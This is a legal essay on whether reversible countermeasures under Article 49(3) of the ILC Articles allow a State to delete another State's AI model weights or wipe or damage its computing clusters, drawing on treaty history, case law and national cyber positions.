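# Reversible countermeasures and the destruction of AI model weights and hardware

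## Countermeasures and the AI assets they might be aimed at

A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that one State takes in response to another State's breach of international law. The act would be unlawful if the other State had not broken the law first, and it must aim to make that State comply. Lawyers call the State that suffered the breach the injured State and the State that committed it the responsible State. International law has no police force, so outside the United Nations Security Council, enforcement falls to individual States, and countermeasures are one of the few means they have short of war.

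Most countermeasures have been economic. In a dispute that went to arbitration in 1978, France refused to let an American airline change to aircraft of a different size in London on flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and the tribunal accepted this as lawful. Under Article 49(3) of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure must as far as possible allow the injured State to resume the obligation it has suspended. A government can restore an air route by lifting the suspension. It is less clear that it could restore an AI model it had deleted or a data centre it had wrecked in another State. The question has some urgency now that governments treat such assets as matters of State. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, counts computing infrastructure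 and model weights among the things a State must control to have "AI sovereignty".

### Countermeasures and retorsion

A State can show displeasure without breaking any rule, for example by expelling a diplomat, cutting off voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. The International Law Commission, in its commentary *Countermeasures*, leaves them outside the law of countermeasures, whatever their motive. Retorsion therefore needs no prior breach by the other State and does not have to be reversible.

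The same conduct can be retorsion or a countermeasure, depending on the obligations the acting State already has. A State that stops giving voluntary aid commits retorsion. When the Netherlands cut off aid to Suriname in 1982, after the military government there had cracked down on its opponents, a treaty entitled Suriname to the money, so the Dutch needed a legal justification. They relied on a fundamental change of circumstances and did not invoke countermeasures. States seldom use that label, which makes their practice hard to interpret. Cyber operations are even harder to classify, because governments disagree on whether merely entering a computer system abroad violates the territorial State's sovereignty. If an intrusion broke no rule, it would be retorsion, and none of the limits described below would apply to it.

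A countermeasure also differs from ending a treaty, because the obligation stays in force and the injured State only declines to perform it for a time. Under Article 22, the prior breach removes the wrongfulness of that non-performance, but only towards the responsible State.

### The ILC Articles

Articles 49 to 54 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or ILC Articles, set out the rules on countermeasures. The International Law Commission, which drafted them, is a body of 34 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law and help develop it. The Commission chose State responsibility as a topic in 1949 and finished the Articles in August 2001.

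The ILC Articles are not a treaty, so no State has ratified them. Since 2001, the General Assembly has been considering whether to turn them into one. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the debate of October and November 2025, some delegations wanted to negotiate a convention for legal certainty, while others feared that negotiation would upset a careful balance. On 15 December 2025, the Assembly adopted another resolution, listed as 80/159 in the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. It will return to the question in 2028.

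Courts nevertheless cite the ILC Articles. Much international law is custom, meaning general practice that States accept as law, and it binds States without their signing a treaty. Because custom is unwritten, a judge who applies it has to find a formulation of the rule. In 2002, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the ILC Articles are not binding as such, but that Article 51, on proportionality, sets out a recognised principle of custom. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, Second Edition* (2023) records 453 instances in which courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the commentaries, up to January 2022.

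That figure needs some care because courts and the Commission have relied on each other. The International Court of Justice relied on the Commission's draft in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, and the Commission then cited the judgment in support of its final text. In October 2025 the British delegate, in the United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), counted the articles among the Commission's most important achievements. However, the articles do not all carry equal weight. Thornton (2025), the American delegate, acknowledged in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that States rely on many of them as an authoritative guide, but maintained that some go beyond existing custom. The conditions for countermeasures are among the contested parts. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*,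 a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, finds hardly any dispute that injured States may take countermeasures, but a good deal of dispute about which of the Commission's conditions bind them as custom.

### Weights, checkpoints and clusters

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model behaves. Engineers store them as files, which anyone with access can copy, so deleting one copy destroys the model only if no other copy survives.

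A training checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. It holds the weights at that moment and the extra data engineers need to continue training from there. Someone who loses the checkpoints but keeps the finished weights can still run the model, but cannot resume the training run from where it stopped.

A cluster is a large group of AI chips, networked so that they can train or run models together. Unlike the files, it is a physical thing in a particular place. It usually belongs to a company. Wiping a cluster erases what its machines store but leaves the machines intact, while damaging it harms the machines themselves.

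### State A and State B

Suppose an AI system running on a cluster in State B is damaging computer networks in State A. B knows this, but refuses A's request to stop the system. The model has 2 trillion weights of 2 bytes each, so the file is 4 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 53 minutes. The cluster holds two copies, and a third may exist somewhere else.

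B's breach is its own failure to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a State must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other States. Under this rule, there is no need to show that the AI system's conduct counts as B's conduct, which would be much harder.

The nearest published precedent is CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a legal exercise from NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. In it, hackers cause an air crash by tampering with air traffic control, and the State from whose territory they worked ignores a request for help. The analysts find a breach because six things hold together:

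- the operation violated the victim State's rights;
- it came from or through the host State's territory;
- it would have been unlawful had the host State carried it out;
- its consequences were serious;
- the host State knew of it, or should have known;
- the host State did not take the measures open to it.

The host State argues that its own law forbids it from interfering with privately owned infrastructure. The analysts give this argument no weight, and B could not rely on a similar law protecting the company that owns the cluster.

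States disagree on whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight others as accepting it. Israel and the United Kingdom see too little State practice to support a binding rule, and New Zealand and Canada have left the question open. The example assumes that B owes A the duty and has breached it, because a countermeasure must respond to a breach. It also assumes that interfering with the model or the cluster would breach an obligation A owes B, since otherwise A would not need to justify the interference.

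### The conditions A has to meet

The breach must already have happened. In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, the report of a joint group of European and Chinese lawyers, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024) agree that a State cannot take countermeasures against a breach it expects, even an imminent one. This rules out countermeasures in many of the cases that worry people about AI, in which a State fears what a foreign system will do once it is finished. In the example, the damage is under way, but A still acts at its own risk. If B did not know about the system and had no reason to, A becomes the wrongdoer, even if it honestly believed that B was in breach. A also bears the burden of proof.

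A may direct countermeasures only at B. They often hurt private companies too, and the Commission accepts that a firm may even go bankrupt when its government loses the benefit of a trade agreement. But while countermeasures may harm an outsider's interests, they do not excuse a violation of its rights. An arbitral tribunal relied on this distinction in *Corn Products v Mexico* (2008), holding that Mexico could not use a grievance against the United States to defeat rights that American investors held themselves. Similarly, if the cluster also stores data for State C, and wiping it breaches an obligation that A owes C, A cannot use its countermeasure against B as a defence against C.

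State A may take countermeasures only to induce State B to meet its obligations under Part Two of the ILC Articles, namely to stop the breach (cessation) and make good the injury (reparation), and not to punish it. The meaning of "induce" is less certain. On a narrow view, a countermeasure works by influencing the other government's choices, so a State that accesses a foreign cluster and stops the harm itself has not induced anyone to act. The wording gives this view some support, and a WTO panel remarked in 2005 that the ILC does not refer to enforcement when discussing countermeasures. Dias takes the broader view that "to induce" can include "to secure". She argues that direct action is sometimes the only thing that works and is often impossible to separate from pressure. Disabling a server fits her argument well because A can offer to restore it once B complies. Deleting the last copy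 of a model fits less well because A has nothing left to restore, although it might still be pressing B for compensation.

Whatever B has done, Article 50 requires A to respect fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals and other peremptory norms (rules that no State may set aside). A must also honour any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two States, and the inviolability of B's diplomats, embassies and archives. If the third copy of the model sat on a server inside B's embassy, A could not use a countermeasure to get at it.

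Article 51 also requires proportionality. The measure has to be commensurate with A's injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. In the 1997 Danube case, Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a shared resource. A would have to weigh the damage to its networks, and the risk of more, against the value of what it destroys and the harm to the cluster's other users. In the air traffic exercise, the victim State floods hundreds of the host's government servers with traffic, and CCDCOE considers that the disruption of unrelated services, including electronic prescriptions, counts against the measure's proportionality.

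Before acting, A must call on B to comply, give notice that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. Article 52 contains an exception for urgent measures that A needs to preserve its rights. The Commission drafted this exception with bank deposits in mind, because a State that gets advance notice can move its money out of reach. B could just as easily send a fresh copy of a 4-terabyte file abroad within an hour of hearing from A, so a warning might defeat the operation. But the exception covers only the notice and the offer to negotiate. Chen and colleagues read the article as requiring the initial demand for compliance even in urgent cases. In the example, A has already made that demand, so B has had time to send a copy abroad, which is one reason to take the possible third copy seriously.

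Finally, a countermeasure is temporary. A must suspend it if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both States, unless B obstructs the proceedings. A must end it once B has fully complied.

### The question, and the limit set by force

May A delete the weights, wipe the cluster or damage the chips, or must it choose something that it can undo?

Physical destruction may amount to a use of force, which a countermeasure can never justify, however grave the prior breach. An arbitral tribunal called this a well-established principle in *Guyana v Suriname* in 2007. Attacks of this kind on computing sites already occur. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a study of cyber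 sabotage between States competing over AI, puts the vast majority of cyber operations below the threshold of force. It adds that many people argue that Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, crossed that threshold, though no State has asserted this. Deleting a file or erasing a disk will usually fall below it, and some damage to hardware may too. In those cases, whether a State may destroy what it cannot restore depends largely on what the reversibility rule in Article 49(3) adds to the other conditions for countermeasures.

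## The origin, wording and legal standing of the reversibility rule

The reversibility rule is the third paragraph of Article 49. Under it, countermeasures "shall, as far as possible, be taken in such a way" that performance of "the obligations in question" can resume. The rule does not contain the word "reversible". Lawyers use that word because the Commission uses it in its commentary and the International Court of Justice had used it in 1997, four years before the Commission finished its text.

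### The wording

The word "shall" makes the paragraph a duty, but the International Law Commission (2001) used milder terms in its draft commentary of July 2001, writing that States "should as far as possible choose countermeasures that are reversible". The words "as far as possible" leave some room for measures that A cannot undo, and how much room is one of the harder questions about the rule.

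The phrase "be taken in such a way" applies when State A chooses its measure and plans how to carry it out. Article 53, which requires A to end the measure once B has complied, applies much later, if at all. A measure can therefore breach Article 49(3) on the day A takes it, even if B refuses to comply for years afterwards.

A must be able to resume its own performance. If A freezes money that B's central bank keeps in A, it stops performing its obligation to let B use the money, and it can start again by releasing the account. Read literally, the sentence requires only this, which is the obligation reading. But the Commission, in the introduction to its chapter on countermeasures, calls them "reversible in their effects in terms of future legal relations". The word "effects" gives some support to the effects reading, on which A must also be able to undo the consequences as far as possible.

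"The obligations in question" are those in Article 49(2), which limits countermeasures to the "non-performance for the time being" of obligations that the injured State owes the responsible State. The plural matters because one act can breach several obligations, as in the Commission's example of an asset freeze that conflicts with several agreements. If A wiped B's cluster, it might violate B's sovereignty and breach a treaty in which A had promised to protect research data stored there. A would have to be able to resume performing both obligations.

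The obligations that A suspends need not resemble the one that B breached. The Commission considered limiting States to "reciprocal" countermeasures and decided against it, partly because the injured State may have no matching obligation to suspend. If an AI system damages A's networks, A could therefore respond by suspending the landing rights of B's airline. This wide choice also weakens A's case if it destroys something, because B can point to the other obligations that A might have suspended.

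The Commission gives its reason for the rule when it explains the phrase "for the time being". Countermeasures should restore a lawful relationship between the injured State and the responsible State, not create "new situations which cannot be rectified whatever the response of the latter State". The responsible State has less reason to comply if compliance will not end the measure.

### The model in the law of treaties

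The Commission took the idea from Article 72(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how States make, suspend and end treaties. A State may suspend a treaty if, for example, the other party has seriously breached it. The treaty continues to exist, but neither party has to perform it during the suspension. In that period, Article 72(2) requires both to "refrain from acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty".

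Suppose one State supplies another with electricity under a treaty. The buyer stops paying, and the supplier lawfully suspends the treaty. The supplier may stop deliveries, but it may not dismantle the power line, because it could not then resume them. The rule protects the possibility of future deliveries but does not make up for the electricity that the buyer went without.

The analogy with countermeasures is imperfect. Article 72(2) binds every party to the suspended treaty, whereas Article 49(3) binds only the State taking the countermeasure. Article 72(2) also has no equivalent of "as far as possible". It governs what States do during a suspension, and the suspension itself changes only their legal position and cannot damage anything, while a countermeasure is often a physical or technical act. When a State wipes a foreign cluster, the same act breaches the obligation and creates any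 obstacle to undoing the damage. A strict ban on obstacles would therefore restrict countermeasures much more than it restricts the suspension of treaties, which may be one reason for the softer wording of Article 49(3).

### The 1996 draft and the Danube case

The Commission completed its first full draft of the articles in 1996, after four decades of work under several rapporteurs. Articles 47 to 50 dealt with countermeasures, but none required them to be reversible. They covered the purpose of countermeasures, negotiation and dispute settlement, proportionality, and a list of prohibited measures that included extreme economic or political coercion. Article 47 came closest, because it allowed an injured State to withhold performance only for as long as the other State failed to comply. This limited how long a countermeasure could last, but did not require that the State be able to undo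 it.

The requirement appeared a year later in the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, with works at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. Many Hungarians came to oppose the project on environmental grounds. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. By then, Czechoslovakia had built much of its part.

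Czechoslovakia then went ahead alone with a plan known as Variant C. In October 1992 it dammed the river on its own territory and ran between 80 and 90 per cent of the water through its own canal before returning it to the main channel. Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, defended Variant C mainly as the nearest possible way of carrying out the 1977 treaty. Its fallback argument was that the diversion was a justified countermeasure.

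The Court found that the diversion met the earlier conditions, since Hungary had broken the treaty and Czechoslovakia had directed the diversion against Hungary after first asking it to resume work. But the Court found the diversion disproportionate. Besides Hungary's loss of its share of the river, it mentioned the continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, a wetland region on the Hungarian side, so it took lasting harm into account in assessing proportionality. Even without a separate reversibility rule, A would have to consider how permanent any damage it did to B's model or cluster would be.

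In paragraph 87, the Court said that a countermeasure's purpose must be to induce the other State to comply, and that the measure "must therefore be reversible". The Court said it did not need to rule on this condition, and it was not obvious whether Variant C met it. Czechoslovakia had called the scheme provisional, and engineers can send water back into an old riverbed, but a wetland that has dried out may not recover.

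The Court did not decide the case on the basis of this remark, so the remark carries less authority than the finding on proportionality. But the Court did call reversibility a condition of lawfulness, although it declined to apply that condition. The word "therefore" shows that the judges deduced the condition from the purpose of countermeasures, and they cited no State practice for it. They did not take it from the Commission either. The Commission's *Countermeasures* records that the Court cited the 1996 draft articles when it set out the conditions in general, but those articles contained no such requirement.

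The Court's phrase also has no qualifier, so taken literally, it would forbid A from deleting the last copy of a model even if nothing else could stop the damage to A's networks.

### The drafting of 2000 and 2001

James Crawford, an Australian international lawyer, became the International Law Commission's Special Rapporteur on State responsibility in 1997, which put him in charge of preparing the drafts. The 1996 draft had grouped countermeasures with reparation. According to the Commission's account of its 2000 session, Crawford's third report moved them to a new part on how States invoke responsibility. He reasoned that an injured State takes countermeasures against a State that will not admit its responsibility and stop its wrongful conduct.

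This change fits well with reversibility, because a State that takes something to apply pressure, rather than to keep as compensation, has to be able to give it back. Crawford also proposed to define countermeasures as a "suspension of performance", a term that implies something temporary.

Governments had objected that the 1996 articles combined categorical rights with the phrase "where appropriate", which left the articles either too rigid or too vague to have much content. Crawford agreed that the wording should be reconsidered, but thought some such qualifications might still be necessary. The phrase "as far as possible" in the reversibility rule can be criticised and defended on the same grounds.

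On 1 August 2000, the Commission sent the main articles on countermeasures to its Drafting Committee, which settles the wording, and on 17 August it took note of the Committee's complete text. By then, the reversibility paragraph provided that a countermeasure was, "as far as possible", not to prevent the resumption of performance. This wording was closer to that of the Vienna Convention, which also specifies what States are not to obstruct.

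The final 2001 text is worded positively and requires countermeasures to "permit" resumption. The Commission also replaced "suspension of performance" in the second paragraph with "non-performance for the time being". The new phrase avoids confusion with the suspension of treaties and better fits duties to refrain from something, such as a duty not to interfere with computers abroad.

Governments had a last opportunity to comment in the General Assembly in the autumn of 2000. Countermeasures by States that were not injured were especially controversial, and the Commission left their legality open in Article 54. It kept the reversibility paragraph and its qualifier. The Commission's commentary cites the Danube judgment as recognising the condition, so the Commission knew that the Court's version had no qualifier, and the difference is unlikely to be an oversight.

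### What governments have said

Many States have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, and some list the conditions for countermeasures. These statements are the most useful recent evidence here because an operation against model weights would usually be a cyber operation. CCDCOE's collection *Countermeasures* quotes statements from 26 States, dating from 2016 to 2024. Of these States, only the Czech Republic and Denmark mention reversibility.

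*Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) requires countermeasures to be reversible as far as possible. *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) does not include this condition. Neither does the list in New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025), which updates a 2020 statement. With Thailand, three States out of 28 include the condition.

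| State | On reversibility | On duration |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic (2024) | "shall be, as far as possible, reversible" | Temporary |
| Denmark (2023) | Should be reversible "to the extent possible", but the meaning for cyber operations "is not clear" | Only while the other State continues its illegal acts |
| Thailand (2025) | "as far as possible reversible" | Temporary |
| Ireland (2023), Netherlands (2019) | Not mentioned | Temporary |
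| Poland (2022) | Not mentioned | Non-performance "for some time" |
| United States (2021) | Not mentioned | Suspension "without undue delay" if the wrongful act has ceased |
| Colombia (2025), New Zealand (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Brazil (2021) | Not mentioned; questions whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures are custom | Not mentioned |

More than 28 positions have been published, and the exact number depends on what one counts. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Government of Republic of Korea Announces its Position* (2025), counted 32 countries in June. Shin (2025), in *National Position of the Republic of Korea*, counted 33 by July, including South Korea. South Korea's position is that lawful countermeasures are available in cyberspace, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

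In 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counted more than 100 States by including those that have spoken only through a joint text, such as the African Union's common position or the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024). This total is evidence of how widely States accept that international law applies to cyber operations, but not of how many accept a particular condition for countermeasures.

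A State's silence on reversibility is hard to interpret. A State that calls countermeasures temporary may think that this covers reversibility, but a brief operation, such as deleting a file, may have a permanent result. Other States refer to the general law without listing its conditions. Finland maintains that the Commission's articles reflect most of the customary requirements, and Germany considers that the usual conditions generally apply to cyber operations too.

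In 2018 the British Attorney General described advance notice as the one area in which the United Kingdom disagreed with the Commission's work on these restrictions. This implies that the United Kingdom did not object to the reversibility rule.

States also tend to write about the rules they want to change or clarify. In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue counts 11 States that have taken a position on countermeasures by States that are not themselves injured, six of which clearly support some form of them. Far fewer have addressed reversibility, perhaps because no government has campaigned against it. But an omission does not always mean consent. Shin notes that the published positions leave considerable gaps and that States are sometimes vague on purpose.

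Denmark's doubt about what reversibility means in cyberspace matters in practice. If State A encrypts State B's files and keeps the key, it can undo the measure itself. If A erases the files, B may be able to restore them from a backup, but A does not control whether the backup exists or works. None of the three States that mention reversibility has said whether the second case would satisfy the rule.

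Two of the 2025 statements take different sides in the disagreement over sovereignty, which determines whether a cyber operation is a countermeasure or only retorsion. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs holds that a State violates sovereignty if its cyber activity causes harmful effects on computer systems in another State's territory. Thailand would therefore expect A to justify an attack on B's cluster, and to comply with the reversibility rule if it relied on countermeasures. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade takes a narrower view of sovereignty and would allow States to take necessary measures "with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors. On that view, briefly disabling a server in B might be only retorsion, but erasing a model that was very expensive to train would be much harder to describe as minimally destructive.

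### Whether the rule is customary law

A rule of customary international law depends on State practice and on the belief that the law requires that practice (*opinio juris*). There is good evidence that countermeasures are provisional, but weaker evidence for a separate duty to choose reversible ones.

The first idea is much older than the Commission's articles. The *Naulilaa* arbitration of 1928 arose from German attacks on Portuguese posts in Angola in 1914, in which German troops destroyed forts. The tribunal described a reprisal as momentarily suspending a rule of international law between two States. "Reprisal" was then the usual term for what lawyers now call a countermeasure, but it included the use of force. The tribunal condemned the attacks because Portugal had committed no prior breach, Germany had made no demand, and the response was out of all proportion. It did not object that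 the destruction was irreversible. The older law treated the departure from the rule as temporary even when the damage was permanent.

Modern practice is more restrained, but the reasons are often unclear. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze but did not confiscate the reserves of Russia's central bank. Delerue reports that scholars have debated whether third States could use countermeasures to make Russia pay reparations. A freeze is easy to lift, so the choice is consistent with the reversibility rule, but governments also worried that confiscation would undermine confidence in their currencies and financial centres. Unless a State says it chose a reversible measure because the law required it, its choice is weak evidence of *opinio juris*.

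Governments sometimes endorse the Commission's conditions as a whole. In a trade dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the European Communities argued in 2005 that custom, as codified in the ILC Articles, subjects countermeasures to strict conditions. The argument suited their case, because they were trying to stop Mexico from using an exception in trade law that contained no such conditions. They did not single out reversibility. The Czech Republic also treats the Commission's conditions as reflecting custom, and lists reversibility among them. Thailand bases the right to take countermeasures on custom and includes reversibility among the limits on that right.

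Brazil is the clearest dissenter. In 2021 it questioned whether there was enough State practice to make the Commission's provisions on countermeasures customary law, and said they had a strong element of progressive development, meaning new law that the Commission was proposing. Brazil also doubts whether countermeasures are lawful at all, and fears that powerful States will abuse them. Its position would therefore not help a State that wanted to destroy another State's data, because if Brazil is right, A may have no right to take any countermeasures.

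Chen and colleagues record that European and Chinese scholars agree on the customary basis of countermeasures. A State could accept that basis and still deny that reversibility is a condition, but it would then have to explain what keeps a countermeasure from becoming a punishment, which custom does not allow. The Court's deduction in the Danube case is strong for this reason. It relies on the purpose of countermeasures, which States constantly affirm, much more than on how many States have mentioned reversibility. However, that purpose alone does not lead to an absolute ban on irreversible measures, because such a measure may still induce the target State to comply if it expects more of the same.

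The qualified rule in Article 49(3) therefore has better support than the Court's unqualified phrase. All three governments that mention reversibility include the qualifier, in almost the same words as the Commission, and none has rejected the rule. An international court would probably apply Article 49(3) if A and B brought their dispute before it, although the direct evidence that States regard the article as binding is still modest.

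A special treaty could change the position, because the Commission's articles on countermeasures apply only where States have not agreed otherwise. If a treaty between A and B prohibited interference with each other's computing facilities in all circumstances, A could not interfere with B's facilities as a countermeasure, even reversibly.

Before arguing that the rule does not bind it in cyberspace, a government would also have to consider its interests elsewhere. In a study for Chatham House (2024), Dias urges States to base their cyber positions on general international law and to consider how those positions could affect other activities. If State A claims that it may permanently destroy State B's data as a countermeasure, B can make the same claim about A's property the next time A is in breach.

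## What has to be reversible: the suspended obligation or the damage done

Suppose State A breaks into the cluster in State B, deletes both copies of the model, and then stays out of B's computers. On the obligation reading of Article 49(3), A can answer any complaint about reversibility by saying that it is respecting B's rights again. On the effects reading, the complaint stands because the model is still gone. The choice between the readings matters for acts like this one, which are over as soon as A has done them. It seldom matters for the countermeasures that States usually take, because lifting a freeze or reopening an air route restores both A's performance and what B was missing.

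Both readings assume that A had an obligation to suspend, and that needs checking first.

### The obligation that deletion breaches

A would be best placed if deleting the weights broke no rule at all. The American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen defended something close to this in their study of AI sabotage, published by the Lieber Institute in 2024. They asked whether the United States could lawfully corrupt or block the data on which China trains its AI systems. Such operations would rarely amount to force, so the main obstacle is the rule against intervention, which prohibits coercive acts aimed at the *domaine réservé*, the matters that a State is free to decide for itself. They argue that corrupting data is not coercive in itself but becomes so if the United States means to dictate what China does or to deprive it of some protected prerogative. They find no rule that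 makes cyber sabotage wrongful as such, and conclude that a carefully designed operation might be lawful.

They had a reason to look for this result. They think developing AI usually does not breach international law, so the United States could not defend the sabotage as a countermeasure, and the sabotage would have to be lawful without any defence. If the same reasoning covered A's deletion, the deletion would be retorsion, and Article 49(3) would not apply.

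The argument is weaker for finished weights than for training data. Corn and Jensen accept that the answer may depend on how valuable the data are at a given stage of AI development, and all the earlier stages serve to produce the weights. The test of intervention also gives a mixed result in the running example. B is not free to ignore its legal duties, so pressing it to stop the damage does not interfere with its *domaine réservé*. But deleting the model also takes away B's choice whether to have that model at all, even in a harmless form, and a government can fairly call that choice a matter of its own policy.

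Corn and Jensen mainly test the sabotage against the rules on force and intervention. They do not treat sovereignty separately, although B would probably invoke it first. Kurosaki sorts governments into three camps on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France and the African Union, whose common position represents 55 States, hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on another State's territory is a violation. Austria took a similar position in 2024 and extended it to industrial espionage, which matters here because a company usually owns the model. Most Western governments, the second camp, require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom and the United States are in the third camp, which keeps the most freedom to operate abroad. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate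 rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

These differences can decide whether A needs a defence. If A deletes one of the two copies on the cluster and the system keeps running from the other, France and the African Union would say that A has violated B's sovereignty. A government that judges by effects might find no violation. If A deletes both copies and the system stops, "loss of functionality" is a fair description, although B would have a weaker objection if the machines were running another model an hour later. On the British view, A has not violated sovereignty in either case and could have broken only the rule against intervention.

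Kurosaki argues that AI is making the permissive positions hard to maintain. The Biden administration introduced the first American export control on advanced model weights. Although Washington rescinded it in May 2025, it had already officially treated the spread of such weights as a national security matter. The British government calls AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. The 24 signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, a State Department initiative, have promised to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A government that describes its own weights in these terms will struggle to claim that erasing another country's weights infringes nothing.

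This is an argument about where the law is heading. Kurosaki accepts that domestic legislation is not in itself *opinio juris*, though he thinks the reasons States give for it may come to count. His examples, stealing weights and poisoning training data, are also harder cases than deletion, because the system keeps running and the victim may notice nothing for months. Deleting the last copy causes an immediate and obvious loss, so if sovereignty protects model weights against anything, deletion is among the most likely acts to be covered.

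As Kurosaki points out, a State that denies the rule, and so sees no violation in an intrusion, also has no breach to answer with countermeasures when somebody attacks its own AI systems. State A can escape Article 49(3) in this way only by leaving its own models less protected.

A treaty could create a more specific obligation. For example, A and B might train a model together and promise each other to keep it available to researchers in both countries. If A deleted the last copy, it would breach that promise and could not resume performing it. A could still resume complying with a general duty to stay out of B's computers, however much it had destroyed.

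### The case for the obligation reading

Article 49(3) is about resuming performance, and the commentary similarly explains "as far as possible" to mean that a State with a choice of effective measures should select one that lets it resume performance. The Commission also qualifies "reversible in their effects", the phrase that seems to best support the other reading, with the words "in terms of future legal relations". On the obligation reading, these effects are legal ones, and reversing them means that A and B can go back to dealing with each other under the same rules.

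Requiring A to be able to erase all the consequences would also rule out nearly all countermeasures, because almost every one causes losses that nobody can undo. An airline never gets back the revenue from flights it could not operate. As an example of a lasting effect, the Commission gives a duty to notify another State of some activity, where notice is worthless once the activity has taken place. Proportionality already deals with excessive harm, so Article 49(3) can be limited to stopping A from making its own future performance impossible, as the electricity supplier does when it dismantles its power line.

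Article 14 of the ILC Articles lends some support, since it provides that a breach by a completed act occurs when the State performs the act, even if the effects continue. On this reading, A's breach began and ended on Monday. By Tuesday A was complying with its duty to respect B's sovereignty, and Article 49(3) required nothing more.

### The case for the effects reading

That last step would permit too much. If it is enough that A can behave lawfully the next day, A can burn an archive, wipe a land registry or delete a model without breaching Article 49(3), provided that the only duty involved is a general one to leave B's property alone. The rule would then apply mainly to frozen accounts and suspended licences, where it is hardly needed, and little or not at all to acts that do permanent harm.

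The Commission, which drafted the rule, did not think it was enough that a State could resume the suspended obligation. *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine*, an early 2024 Just Security article by the international lawyer Federica Paddeu, reviews the Commission's discussions. The Commission's examples of reversible measures included asset freezes, trade embargoes and the suspension of licences or overflight, while its examples of irreversible ones included destroying an embassy. A State that destroys an embassy can still respect the inviolability of the next one, so destroying an embassy would count as reversible if only the obligation mattered.

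Article 49(2) points in the same direction, since "for the time being" describes something with a duration. A's failure to respect B's sovereignty lasted for the few minutes of the intrusion, but B's loss was permanent. Paragraph 7 of the commentary warns against situations that cannot be rectified, which fits this case well. Once the last copy is gone, B will not get the model back even if it closes the project and pays A in full. Paragraph 9 adds that it may be impossible to reverse "all of the effects" of a countermeasure, which would be an odd concession if effects were irrelevant. It also warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

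Anyone who adopts the effects reading has to explain why the airline's lost revenue does not count. Paddeu distinguishes a measure from its consequences. The acting State must be able to undo the measure, in law by returning to compliance and in fact by ending the state of affairs it created, but it does not have to undo every consequence. Reopening the air route satisfies this test, even if the airline has become insolvent in the meantime.

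The missing file is exactly what A set out to bring about, so A could not convincingly use this distinction to describe the intrusion as the measure and the missing file as a consequence, like the airline's losses. The airline loses revenue because passengers make other arrangements. A better parallel to that lost revenue would be the loss of customers who leave the AI company while its model is unavailable. A would have to be able to restore the model, but it would not have to win those customers back.

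Leaving aside for now how much "as far as possible" excuses, the readings sort A's options as follows.

| What A does | Can A undo it, on the obligation reading? | Can A undo it, on the effects reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends landing rights for B's airline | Yes | Yes, although the lost revenue remains |
| Encrypts the weights and keeps the key | Yes | Yes, if the key works |
| Deletes the last copy, breaching only B's sovereignty | Yes | No |
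| Deletes the last copy of a model that it promised by treaty to preserve | No | No |

Only the third row is in dispute. There, the obligation reading would let A destroy a model that only the general law protects but not one that a treaty mentions, even though the loss is the same. With Paddeu's limit, the effects reading avoids this awkward result and also fits the Commission's examples. It is probably the better view, although the wording of Article 49(3) alone favours the obligation reading. The International Court of Justice did not have to choose between the two readings in the Danube case, and most of the recent argument about the point concerns money.

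### Russia's frozen reserves

In 2022, the European Union and the G7 countries froze about €260 billion of Russian central bank reserves. Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) puts the amount held in the EU at about €210 billion, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The freeze is reversible whether the test applies to the suspended obligation or to the damage done, because Russia still owns the money. The controversy is about giving the money to Ukraine.

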